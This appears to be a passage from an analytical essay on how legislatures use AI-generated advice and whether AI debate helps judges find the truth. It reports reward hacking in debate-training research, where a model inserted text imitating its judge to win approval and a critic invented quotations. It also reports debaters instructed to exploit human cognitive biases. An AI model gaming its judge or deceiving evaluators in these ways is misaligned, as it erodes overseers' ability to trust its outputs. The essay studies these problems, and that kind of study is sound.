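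Other research that Sevier reviews gives some reason to doubt that judges will learn much from watching a contest between experts. People are generally no better than chance at detecting lies. They rely more on superficial cues, such as the speaker's attractiveness, when they are rushed or distracted, and reason more carefully when they have time and feel personally responsible for the decision. Legislators at a crowded hearing who will vote with their party anyway have neither the time nor that sense of responsibility.

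Sevier's own example of expert failure comes from an adversarial trial. Two infant sons of Sally Clark, an English solicitor, died suddenly, and the government charged her with murder. A paediatrician, Roy Meadow, testified that the chance of two such natural deaths in one family was 1 in 73 million. He had multiplied the chance of one such death, 1 in 8,543, by itself.

That calculation is valid only if the deaths are independent, but a family that has lost one child in this way may have genetic or environmental risks that endanger the next. If, for illustration, the chance of a second death were 1 in 100, the chance of both would be about 1 in 854,000, 85 times as high as the calculated figure. According to Sevier, the lawyers, the judge, the jury and several appeal judges missed the error at first. Clark spent more than three years in prison before a court overturned her conviction.

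The defence had every reason to attack the figure and could cross-examine the man who produced it, but it needed someone who would ask whether the two deaths were independent. A legislature that adopts Sevier's compromise and lets opposing parties question a neutral adviser in public should therefore also pay for a technical expert for each party to read the adviser's calculations before the hearing.

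## How do legislatures use machine-generated advice, and what errors have followed?

AI has made advice much easier to produce than to check. Legislatures now receive machine-generated advice, meaning briefings, analyses, summaries or draft bills that come wholly or largely from an AI system. Most of these systems are large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to write new text on request. Parliaments have officially adopted some for limited purposes, but many members and staff have simply started using commercial chatbots.

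### Official tools and unofficial ones

Most of the official tools do clerical work. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and flag those that members may have filed only to delay a vote (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a programme called Ulysses to classify legislative material. It is adding a chat assistant and making it easier for staff to use outside models.

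New Zealand's drafting office has been more cautious. In 2025 it tested whether AI could draft clause-by-clause explanatory notes for bills, and it raised concerns about over-reliance and control of data in connection with the test. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found flaws in legislation that were letting online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. Prime Minister Kristen Michal then encouraged parliament to consider checking bills with AI.

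Legislatures are planning larger systems. *'Parliament has not been immune to AI slop'* (Collins, 2026) reported in July that the European Parliament was about to launch a secure platform with models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral. In March, the Library of Congress asked for an extra $5.4 million for a platform that would analyse legislative data for the Congressional Research Service, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

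| Legislature | What the AI does | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Italian Senate | Groups amendments and spots overlaps | In service |
| Italian Chamber of Deputies | Summarises amendments and checks bills against drafting standards | Project with the Chamber's backing |
| Brazilian Chamber of Deputies | Classifies legislative material and answers staff questions | Classification in service, chat assistant on its way |
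| New Zealand's drafting office | Drafts explanatory notes | Trial |
| Estonian parliament | Would check bills for mistakes | Proposal |
| European Parliament | Gives access to several commercial models | About to launch in July 2026 |
| US House, drafting office | Shows how a bill would change existing law | In service |
| US House, drafting office | Helps with legal research, using Microsoft Copilot | Trial |
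| Congressional Research Service | Would analyse legislative data | Funding request |

Unofficial use is harder to count. In US states, lawmakers and lobbyists use AI to transcribe hearings from YouTube so they can follow hundreds of bills at once, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*. In CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), the Canadian MP Scott Reid describes asking an AI during question period which rule a heckler was breaking. The clerk could check that answer in a minute, but nobody in the chamber could check an AI's answer about whether a pension reform will save money.

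### Drafts that need more work than a blank page

Lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel turn ideas from members of the US House into legal text. In 2026 Politico reported that they were struggling with error-filled drafts that congressional staff and outside groups had written with ChatGPT and Claude. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarises the report, which drew on interviews with eight officials who had worked with the office. Someone who had advised the office on AI said its lawyers spend longer fixing such drafts than they would writing the bills themselves.

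That comparison is one anonymous person's impression, and the office's figures support it only partly. Politico cited a 72 per cent rise in requests, from 3,271 in the first 60 days of the previous Congress to 5,623 in the first 60 days of this one. Over the first 13 months, requests rose only 5.7 per cent, from 21,979 to 23,239. Excluding the first 60 days, they fell about 6 per cent, from 18,708 to 17,616. Members seem to have sent only slightly more requests, but sent them earlier.

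AI could add to the office's work even without more requests, if each draft takes longer to correct. If one request in ten came with an AI draft and took twice as long as usual, the office would have 10 per cent more work. Warren Burke, who heads the office, told Congress in March that it was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". He added that outside drafts often take significantly longer to review, whether a person or a computer wrote them. The office has 59 per cent more lawyers than three Congresses ago, but their average experience has fallen by 22 per cent.

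Politico found no bill put to a vote in either chamber that was entirely written by AI. The lawyers may be catching the bad drafts, or some may have gone unnoticed, since staff told Politico that people who use AI tend not to mention it. In the one public incident, Representative Anna Paulina Luna drew criticism in June for a Claude-generated summary of an amendment, though she said she had not used AI to write the amendment itself. An error in a summary can matter as much as one in the bill, because some members will read only the summary.

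### How much of what members say is AI-written?

Parliaments publish speeches, so researchers can study them more easily than private briefings. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and estimated that AI drafts one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. The rate among Australian and Canadian MPs was three times the British rate, and the rate in the US House was nearly as high as theirs. The US Senate and New Zealand's House had the lowest rates.

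More than half of British MPs barely used AI to write their speeches, while a minority used it heavily. Ministers and party leaders, who have larger speechwriting teams, rarely gave AI-written speeches. If the heavy users turn to AI because they have little staff help, they will also have little help checking what it writes.

The Canadian figures are not quite consistent. CityNews reports that The Economist's estimate for Canada was up to 20 per cent in late 2025, which is only twice the British figure of 10 per cent rather than three times. British use has been rising, so the threefold comparison may refer to an earlier period. The Economist tested only contributions of more than 100 words, and the share may differ for shorter ones.

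Pangram's maker claims one false alarm in 24,000 texts. Smith (2026), a press gallery journalist, suspects in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* that the Canadian estimate is too high, because party leaders' offices supply MPs with talking points and civil servants write some of their speeches. Formulaic human prose might well look machine-generated. But Canadian MPs were reading out such scripts long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Pangram flags very few parliamentary speeches from before then.

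*how does congressmember use ai* analyzes congressional speeches by tracking words that AI models overuse. It avoids AI-text detectors because they produce false positives. A rise in the use of those words cannot prove that members used AI, because people also pick up fashionable words from each other.

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, show how much false alarms matter. They trained a detector on older British and Swedish parliamentary texts, and on new versions that AI models had written from summaries of them. In tests, the British detector wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of paragraphs by human authors. If such errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a human text of 12 paragraphs would be

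1 − 0.938¹² ≈ 0.54

Suvanto and colleagues therefore counted only paragraphs that the detector classified with high confidence. It then flagged at least one paragraph in 2.35 per cent of British texts from 2021, and in 15.45 per cent of those from the first four months of 2026. The 2021 cases must nearly all be false alarms. If false alarms are still as common and the detector misses nothing, the true share for 2026 is

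(0.1545 − 0.0235) / (1 − 0.0235) ≈ 13 per cent

Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) leaves out this correction. It lists 3.5 per cent of British texts from 2022 as having some AI content, although ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that year.

When Suvanto and colleagues classified each text as a whole, false alarms almost disappeared and estimates of AI use were much lower. The detector flagged 2.1 per cent of British texts in 2026 and 6.5 per cent of Swedish ones in the 2025–26 session. Estimates for the same texts can therefore differ sevenfold, depending on whether one flagged paragraph is enough to count the whole text.

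AI detectors cannot tell whether AI supplied a member's argument or only tidied the sentences. They will also miss a false statistic that a member takes from a chatbot and repeats in his or her own words. The Canadian MP Luc Berthold told CityNews that he uses AI for research and will keep a sentence if it is really good. The detector Pangram might flag very little of his speeches, even if much of their information came from AI.

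### A test on Romanian laws

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) tested the content of machine advice more directly. Romanian law proposals come with an official memorandum that gives the reasons for them. Lucau and Voicu gave six commercial models detailed descriptions of 15 proposals, without the memoranda, and asked each model to write the most likely memorandum for each proposal five times. Another AI model compared the resulting 450 memoranda with the official versions and scored them from 1 to 5.

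| Model | Overall closeness | Coverage of the arguments | Agreement on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The models did best on proposals that followed a familiar pattern, such as those putting a European Union directive into Romanian law, where scores averaged 4.53. They did worst on proposals with a particular political history. Scores averaged 3.93 for a plan to set aside money for one religious institution, because the models generated plausible general reasons for it instead of the real ones.

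Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap between the quality of its arguments and the accuracy of its facts. It produced the right kinds of argument but supported some of them with invented article numbers, wrong dates and false references to institutions. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap", because a well-organised memorandum discourages the reader from checking it. This effect is plausible, but they did not test it on legislative staff.

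The scores probably overstate the models' performance. The AI judge never scored an answer below 3 out of 5, and it tended to score longer answers higher. The top three models wrote about twice as much as the others, so length may explain part of their lead. Five attempts at the same 15 proposals are also much weaker evidence than 75 different proposals would be. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may invent less.

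A more basic problem is that an official memorandum is the sponsors' case for their proposal. A model that scored 5 would have reproduced that case, including its omissions. The test is therefore better evidence that AI can write a convincing justification than that it would warn a member about a flaw.

### Five kinds of machine error

Invented sources are the easiest errors to catch, because anyone can look up an article number and find that it doesn't exist, but someone still has to check. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the House drafting office, told Politico that wrong references to statutes were a sure way to introduce "thousands of bugs into our legal system".

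A misreading of the law is harder to spot, because the draft may contain nothing invented. Wade Ballou, who led the drafting office until 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether money should be a tax credit, deduction, exclusion or grant. Suppose a member wants to give families $1,000 each. A $1,000 credit takes that amount off a family's tax bill, while a $1,000 deduction takes it off the family's taxable income, which saves $220 at a tax rate of 22 per cent. A family that owes no tax gets nothing from a deduction but would get the full $1,000 from a grant. A draft that used the wrong term could therefore leave out the poorest families.

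Readers can check every sentence of a machine-generated text and still miss an omission, unless they know what should have been there. Politico's sources described one such error in AI drafts, defining "state" as only the 50 states, which can exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal programme. Similarly, a briefing might list three effects of a bill and miss a fourth.

There are more measurements of political slant. Lucau and Voicu cite a 2025 test by the company Promptfoo, which used 2,500 political statements and placed all the leading models it tested left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 the closest to neutral. They also cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues with more than 19,000 participants, in which seven models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, especially when arguing for Democratic positions. Neither study measured slant in briefings. Promptfoo's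 result depends on where its test puts the centre, and the result from Chen and colleagues may partly reflect who the participants were.

Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of local politics is a bigger danger to legislators than a fixed slant. They may be right, but they scored memoranda for closeness to the official text, not for political leaning, so their experiment could not have detected any slant.

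Agreement with the user's framing, which AI researchers call sycophancy, is the least documented of the five in legislative work. A staffer who asks a chatbot why a bill will reduce crime is likely to get reasons why it will. The Romanian test shows how this can happen but not how often, because every prompt asked for a justification and none asked whether the proposal was a good idea. A better test would have a model argue for a bill in one session and against it in another, and compare its forecasts of the bill's effects. Human researchers also face leading questions, but an experienced one can tell the member that the question is wrong.

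Several of these errors can occur together. Suvanto and colleagues cite a 2025 test for the European Broadcasting Union in which professional journalists evaluated more than 3,000 AI answers. Nearly half of the answers had at least one significant problem, and a fifth had major inaccuracies.

### What changes when the adviser is a machine

Human advisers make all these mistakes too, but at greater expense. Stokel-Walker gives an example from the British government, whose Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry into themes in around two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the work, or about 1.6 seconds per response if they had looked at every one. They must have checked a sample or only the themes, which is sensible, but a sample can easily miss a rare and important objection.

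AI also makes it easier to produce text in large volumes. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, warns that AI could flood public consultations and undermine their legitimacy. It could also flood legislatures with amendments. If a party can produce 5,000 of them in an afternoon, the Italian Senate will need its sorting software much more than it does now, and members will depend on that software to identify which amendments matter.

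Much of this advice comes from a few companies. Congress spends nine-tenths of its AI budget with OpenAI, according to The Next Web. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School, worries that an outage, a sudden change to a model or pressure from a supplier could affect decisions. Many offices using the same model can also make the same mistake at once.

An AI model has no career to protect. The company that makes it has a reputation to protect, but is unlikely to lose many customers over one bad memorandum about a Romanian law. Lucau and Voicu point out that a politician can judge a human adviser by track record and affiliations, but cannot inspect the data and training behind an AI model, whose biases may change with the next version. In economic models of biased advice, a committee can often allow for an adviser's bias because it knows what the adviser wants. It cannot do this for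 an AI model without knowing the direction of its bias.

The loss of knowledge among staff may be the most serious change. Staff who draft with AI no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply", according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, which also summarises Politico's report. A staffer who writes a tax proposal without AI has to choose between a credit and a grant, and learns the difference by doing so. A staffer who uses an AI draft may not know there was a choice until a lawyer asks what the member intended. Members also rely on their staff to judge rival experts, so this loss of knowledge could weaken any adversarial procedure as well as the original advice.

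### Rules that ask for labels

In its 2024 guidelines, the Inter-Parliamentary Union tells parliaments to "label AI-assisted documents, specifying the tool and version used". It also makes supporting openness about AI a key responsibility of members. Suvanto and colleagues stress that none of this is binding. The British government gives its own employees similar advice.

National rules on AI vary. The US House announced an AI policy in September 2024, according to Schuman's (2026) testimony to a House appropriations subcommittee. The House has authorised Copilot, and its drafting office is testing it. But Charlotte Lee, who helped design the office's bill-comparison tool, complained to Politico that the office's lawyers cannot use commercial AI on drafts that others have used it to write. In Canada, the Conservatives have no specific party rule on AI-written speeches, the New Democrats are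 developing a policy and the Greens leave the decision to each MP.

Members have good reason not to disclose that they used AI. In polling for The Economist, British voters objected to AI in speeches more than in any other kind of political writing, with policy papers second. An MP who follows the disclosure guidelines therefore risks criticism that a colleague who says nothing will avoid. Suvanto and colleagues searched their recent British and Swedish texts for the names of popular AI models and related terms, and found no disclosures.

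A label is a warning to readers to be careful, but even if everyone followed the labelling rule, nobody would be required to look for mistakes or contest the advice. The House drafting office comes closer to providing that check, because its lawyers review drafts for errors and its comparison tool returns an error message when it cannot place a change with confidence. But the lawyers' job is to make a bill do what its sponsor wants, and they do not test the sponsor's evidence that the policy will work.

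## Does debate between AI systems help a judge find the truth?

If one AI system writes a briefing, a second could challenge its evidence within minutes. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, decides between them. Researchers proposed debate as a way to supervise and train AI, and most experiments still have that purpose. They also come closest to testing whether a legislator would learn more from two opposing AI advisers than from one.

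### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a game in which two AI systems answer the same question. They then take turns making statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. A system trained this way should learn to give answers it can defend, and people could then use its answers without holding a debate every time.

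The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An invented example shows why this might be true. An adviser adds up a budget of 1,024 items and deliberately reports a false total. The opponent asks for the subtotals of the two halves. These have to add up to the false total, so at least one of them is false too. The opponent picks a false one and asks the adviser to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds only one item remains (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the judge can expose the lie by looking up a single figure.

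The opponent must already have added up the items to know which half is wrong. That is easy for a budget, but the original theory allowed the honest side an exponential number of computing steps, which quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and designed rules under which the honest side can win with far less computing, even if the dishonest side uses an exponential amount.

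Forecasts are a harder case for legislatures, because no series of questions about a forecast leads to a figure the judge can look up.

### Mixed results before 2025

The first experiments used people as debaters. Parrish and colleagues had them argue for one or two turns about questions on a long text, which did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, held longer exchanges in which debaters could quote the text and judges could ask questions, and found that debate did help. They also dropped the 2018 proposal's rule that the judge should automatically vote against any debater caught lying. The rule would be dangerous with a fallible judge, who might mistake a true but unfamiliar claim for a lie.

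Khan and colleagues (2024) got good results with AI debaters. In their experiments, as in those of Michael and colleagues, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) let weak AI judges see the same material as the debaters, the benefits were small or absent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this contrast to mean that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge reason about it. Finding evidence could still be useful in a parliament, because a member who has not read a 300-page report is in much the same position as a judge who cannot see the text.

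### Debating COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, all of which fact-checkers had already compared with the scientific literature.

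In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In another 448, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned at random, so it defended the wrong answer about half the time. Researchers call this second arrangement "consultancy", and it is the usual baseline in debate experiments. In both arrangements, the AI could cite sources and the judge could ask it questions.

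| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single advocate | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate's lead over the single advocate was not statistically significant among sceptical judges (p = 0.2). Both groups gained about 7 points from debate, so the results do not show that it works better on people with mainstream views. The leads differ because the single advocate made mainstream judges worse and sceptical judges somewhat better. The difference between the groups could also be chance, since a direct test of it gave p = 0.13.

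Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a judge who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate, slightly better than that baseline. After hearing a single advocate they scored 0.335, because they were confidently wrong much too often.

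These results are encouraging, but the 896 sessions came from only 68 people, and several verdicts from one person are weaker evidence than the same number from different people. Even with debate, nearly a third of the verdicts were wrong.

### A very bad adviser

A more serious weakness of the comparison with a single advocate is that the advocate is wrong half the time. No legislature would keep such an adviser, so a procedure can outperform the advocate without being better than the advice members already get.

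The results from Rahman and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much this matters. When the single advocate argued for the right answer, judges were right in 183 of 218 sessions, or 84 per cent. When it argued for the wrong one, they were right in 86 of 230, or 37 per cent. If judges reacted in the same way to an adviser who was right with probability *p*, their accuracy would be

0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*)

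This equals debate's 70.1 per cent when *p* is about 0.70. With an adviser who was right 90 per cent of the time, the judges would be right about 79 per cent of the time. If they believed everything the adviser said, they would be right 90 per cent of the time.

The estimate is rough, because people would probably trust an adviser more if they knew it was reliable, which would help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. An AI model's own mistakes may also be harder to spot than wrong answers it was assigned to defend. But the calculation shows that most of debate's 10-point lead could disappear against a moderately good adviser.

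The single-advocate baseline also gets worse as AI improves. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Khan and colleagues that judges agreed more often with stronger single advocates and became less accurate as a result. Debate's lead over this baseline could therefore grow with each new model even if debate itself did not improve.

Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic adviser, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could consult the model and knew that it was usually but not always right. The researchers had picked the questions so that GPT-3.5's direct answer was correct for exactly three of the four.

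Participants started at about 55 per cent accuracy and reached 71 per cent after consulting the model. The model alone scored 75 per cent, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Some caught its mistakes by rephrasing questions until its answers conflicted, but overall participants rejected too many correct answers to match its score.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the planned tests found no overall benefit. In an unplanned analysis, the two-sided arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. A legislature most needs help with those questions, although it cannot know in advance which they are. The format was also weaker than a real debate, because neither argument answered the other.

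A fair test for a legislature would compare debate with a competent adviser who chooses its own answer, and with simply believing that adviser.

### Subjects that few people know

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger debater, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. Each participant picked a statement, read a debate or questioned a single advocate, and picked again. Nobody judged more than one case, which avoids the problem of repeated verdicts from the same person.

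Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate, a statistically significant change. It fell from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent after a single advocate, but that change was not significant. These results do not show that debate was better than the advocate, because the debate group started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and had more room to improve.

Comparing where the groups finished gives debate a lead of 8.9 points. The reported percentages imply that there were 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the standard error of that lead is about

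√(0.576 × 0.424/92 + 0.4875 × 0.5125/80) ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 points. A lead of that size could easily arise by chance. The final 57.6 per cent is also not clearly better than guessing in a group of 92. I would treat this experiment as modest support for the COVID-19 results, which it resembles in direction, and not as independent proof.

When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, and giving confident members more weight raised it to 65.3 per cent. These figures come from regrouping existing participants, so they are not a separate confirmation. Groups that discussed the debate afterwards did not become more accurate, going from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. This suggests that committee members should record their judgements before discussing them.

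Confident judges were also more likely to be right. Across the debate and discussion groups, judges were right 61.3 per cent of the time after reading a debate. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the judges.

### When the better speaker wins

A debate can fail even if the honest side has the better evidence, because judges also respond to presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same facts and could not invent new ones. In most of the dialogues, the researchers had one side argue in a style designed to exploit a common bias in human judgement. That side was sometimes right and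 sometimes wrong.

Each of 369 people judged one dialogue. The slanted presentation moved their verdicts towards the side using it by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for all four styles tested were in the same direction, but none was statistically significant by itself. Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points in the COVID-19 study. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but a slant of this size could plausibly cancel much of the accuracy gained from debate.

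The experiment measured what a determined persuader might do, not how AI systems normally argue. Liu and colleagues instructed the debaters to use the slanted styles. They also tried each dialogue on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the slanted side and none moved away. A lobbyist could test a submission the same way before sending it. But only one side in each dialogue used a slanted style. In a real dispute both might, and the effects could partly offset each other.

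Only 30 per cent of the judges who read a slanted dialogue correctly named the slanted side. These judges chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. Spotting the slant may have protected them, but they answered the question about slant after giving their verdict, so some may just have accused the side they had already rejected.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But the same side always spoke first within each story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the second pair may have been harder. Carro and colleagues had found an advantage for the second speaker in earlier work, so they had both debaters write at the same time. A legislature could do the same to avoid any effect of speaking order.

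People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict, rather than a suspect's motive or opportunity, were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Telling other judges to check the evidence first might help them, but nobody has tested that here. The people who cited physical evidence may also have been more careful readers, who are better at detective stories for other reasons.

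*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI changed people's attitudes more than ordinary people or elite competitive debaters did. It also compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points, and AI moved them 5.9 points more than that (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). Typing may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since much of their skill presumably lies in talking to people.

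The comparison measured changes in attitude, so it cannot show whether AI made anyone better informed. But it is a reason to avoid hearings in which only one side has AI write its arguments. If a trade association submits AI-polished arguments and a civil servant replies unaided, the association may win even when the civil servant is right. Using two AI debaters of equal ability would remove that advantage, but both could still be good at misleading the judge.

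### When the judge is also an AI

A research service that produces hundreds of briefings a week could not hold a debate before human judges on each one. It might want an AI model to judge instead, but the results with AI judges are much less consistent. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to several AI models and got these results from models that had received no instructions about what to believe.

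| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so a debate gave them little useful information and could make their answers less accurate. Gemma, a small model, performed worst, doing no better than guessing after reading arguments from a far stronger model. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which fits the earlier experiments with hidden texts.

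Rahman and colleagues had been more optimistic about AI judges. In their study, GPT-4o matched the human judges' accuracy after debate, at 69.8 per cent, and reached 78.5 per cent when told to judge as a person with a particular background and beliefs. Carro and colleagues gave similar instructions but made half the assigned beliefs false. None of the commercial models they tested this way got above 61 per cent after a debate.

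Elasky and colleagues give the best account so far of when a critic helps. They gave programming and logic problems to five pairs of models, each with a stronger adviser and a weaker judge. The adviser chose its own answer and defended it, which is a fairer baseline than an advocate who must defend a wrong answer half the time. In the debate version, a critic also examined the answer and could agree or disagree. The judge then decided whether the answer was correct.

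In three of the five pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers that the judge would otherwise have accepted. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

The successful pairs differed from the others in two ways. First, their critics were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Skill at solving the problems does not explain the difference, since the stronger model was the better solver in all five pairs. Second, the judges in the successful pairs checked what the critic said. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, reviewers examined correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of them without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. The judge had started to summarise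 the disagreement instead of investigating it. A busy legislative assistant might do the same with two opposed briefings.

One critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added almost nothing, so the procedure would be cheap to run. However, five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers identified the two conditions from the same pairs the conditions are meant to explain. The size of the benefit also depended on the wording of the instructions. In one pair, the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. An office that wanted to use a critic could first test it on old questions whose answers it now knows.

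### Training with a critic

These experiments tested existing AI models, while the 2018 proposal was about training them. A model trained with an AI judge gradually learns to give the answers the judge rewards, which may not be true. Researchers call this problem reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker Google model as judge. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them to see when the judge was wrong. Without a critic, the model soon learned ways to win the judge's approval without being right. It began to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, and by 30 per cent of the way through training it did so in about 90 per cent of its solutions. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

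In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic that attacked the solutions. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If six favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy did not collapse after its peak.

The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap:

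(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting reliability more important than the higher peak in accuracy. They are probably right for policy advice, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so does not know when to stop.

However, the critic did not become honest. The researchers rewarded it for defeating the solver, and it learned to quibble over ambiguous wording even when instructed to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. When they weakened the judge further, the critic also invented quotations from the solution. In this setting, letting the solver reply helped the judge, although the solver became more aggressive too. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly.

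In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. The limit kept the contest balanced, but they acknowledge that it also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. In mathematics a critic can often point to one faulty line, but it might need several pages to show why a pension forecast's assumption about retirement ages is wrong. A judge that would be swayed by the length of that objection is not ready to rule on the forecast.

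## Do several AI advisers amount to several opinions?

A research service that does not trust an AI judge could ask several models the same question and adopt the most common answer. The reliability of that answer depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated, which researchers have begun to measure.

### Counting shared mistakes

Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error because good models agree mostly when both are right. If two models are each right on 90 per cent of questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81 per cent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

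They used results from two public leaderboards. On Helm, 71 models answered questions with four options, so two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would match 33 per cent of the time. The actual figure was about 60 per cent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, most questions had ten options, and pairs matched 42 per cent of the time against 13 per cent by chance. The second result is nearly as strong as the first. The models covered 40 per cent of the distance between chance and perfect agreement on Helm, and 34 per cent on Hugging Face:

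(0.423 − 0.127) / (1 − 0.127) ≈ 0.34

If two models give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, that is weak evidence that they share a flaw, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes this point about raw agreement rates in general. A legislator has little reason to care whether the models share a flaw or were both misled by a tempting answer, since the second opinion repeats the mistake either way.

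These agreement rates measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they cannot serve as correlation coefficients in the formula for correlated advisers. If two models each miss 10 per cent of questions and their errors are unrelated, both miss 1 per cent of them. They might choose the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of the questions they both miss, and the correlation between their errors would still be zero.

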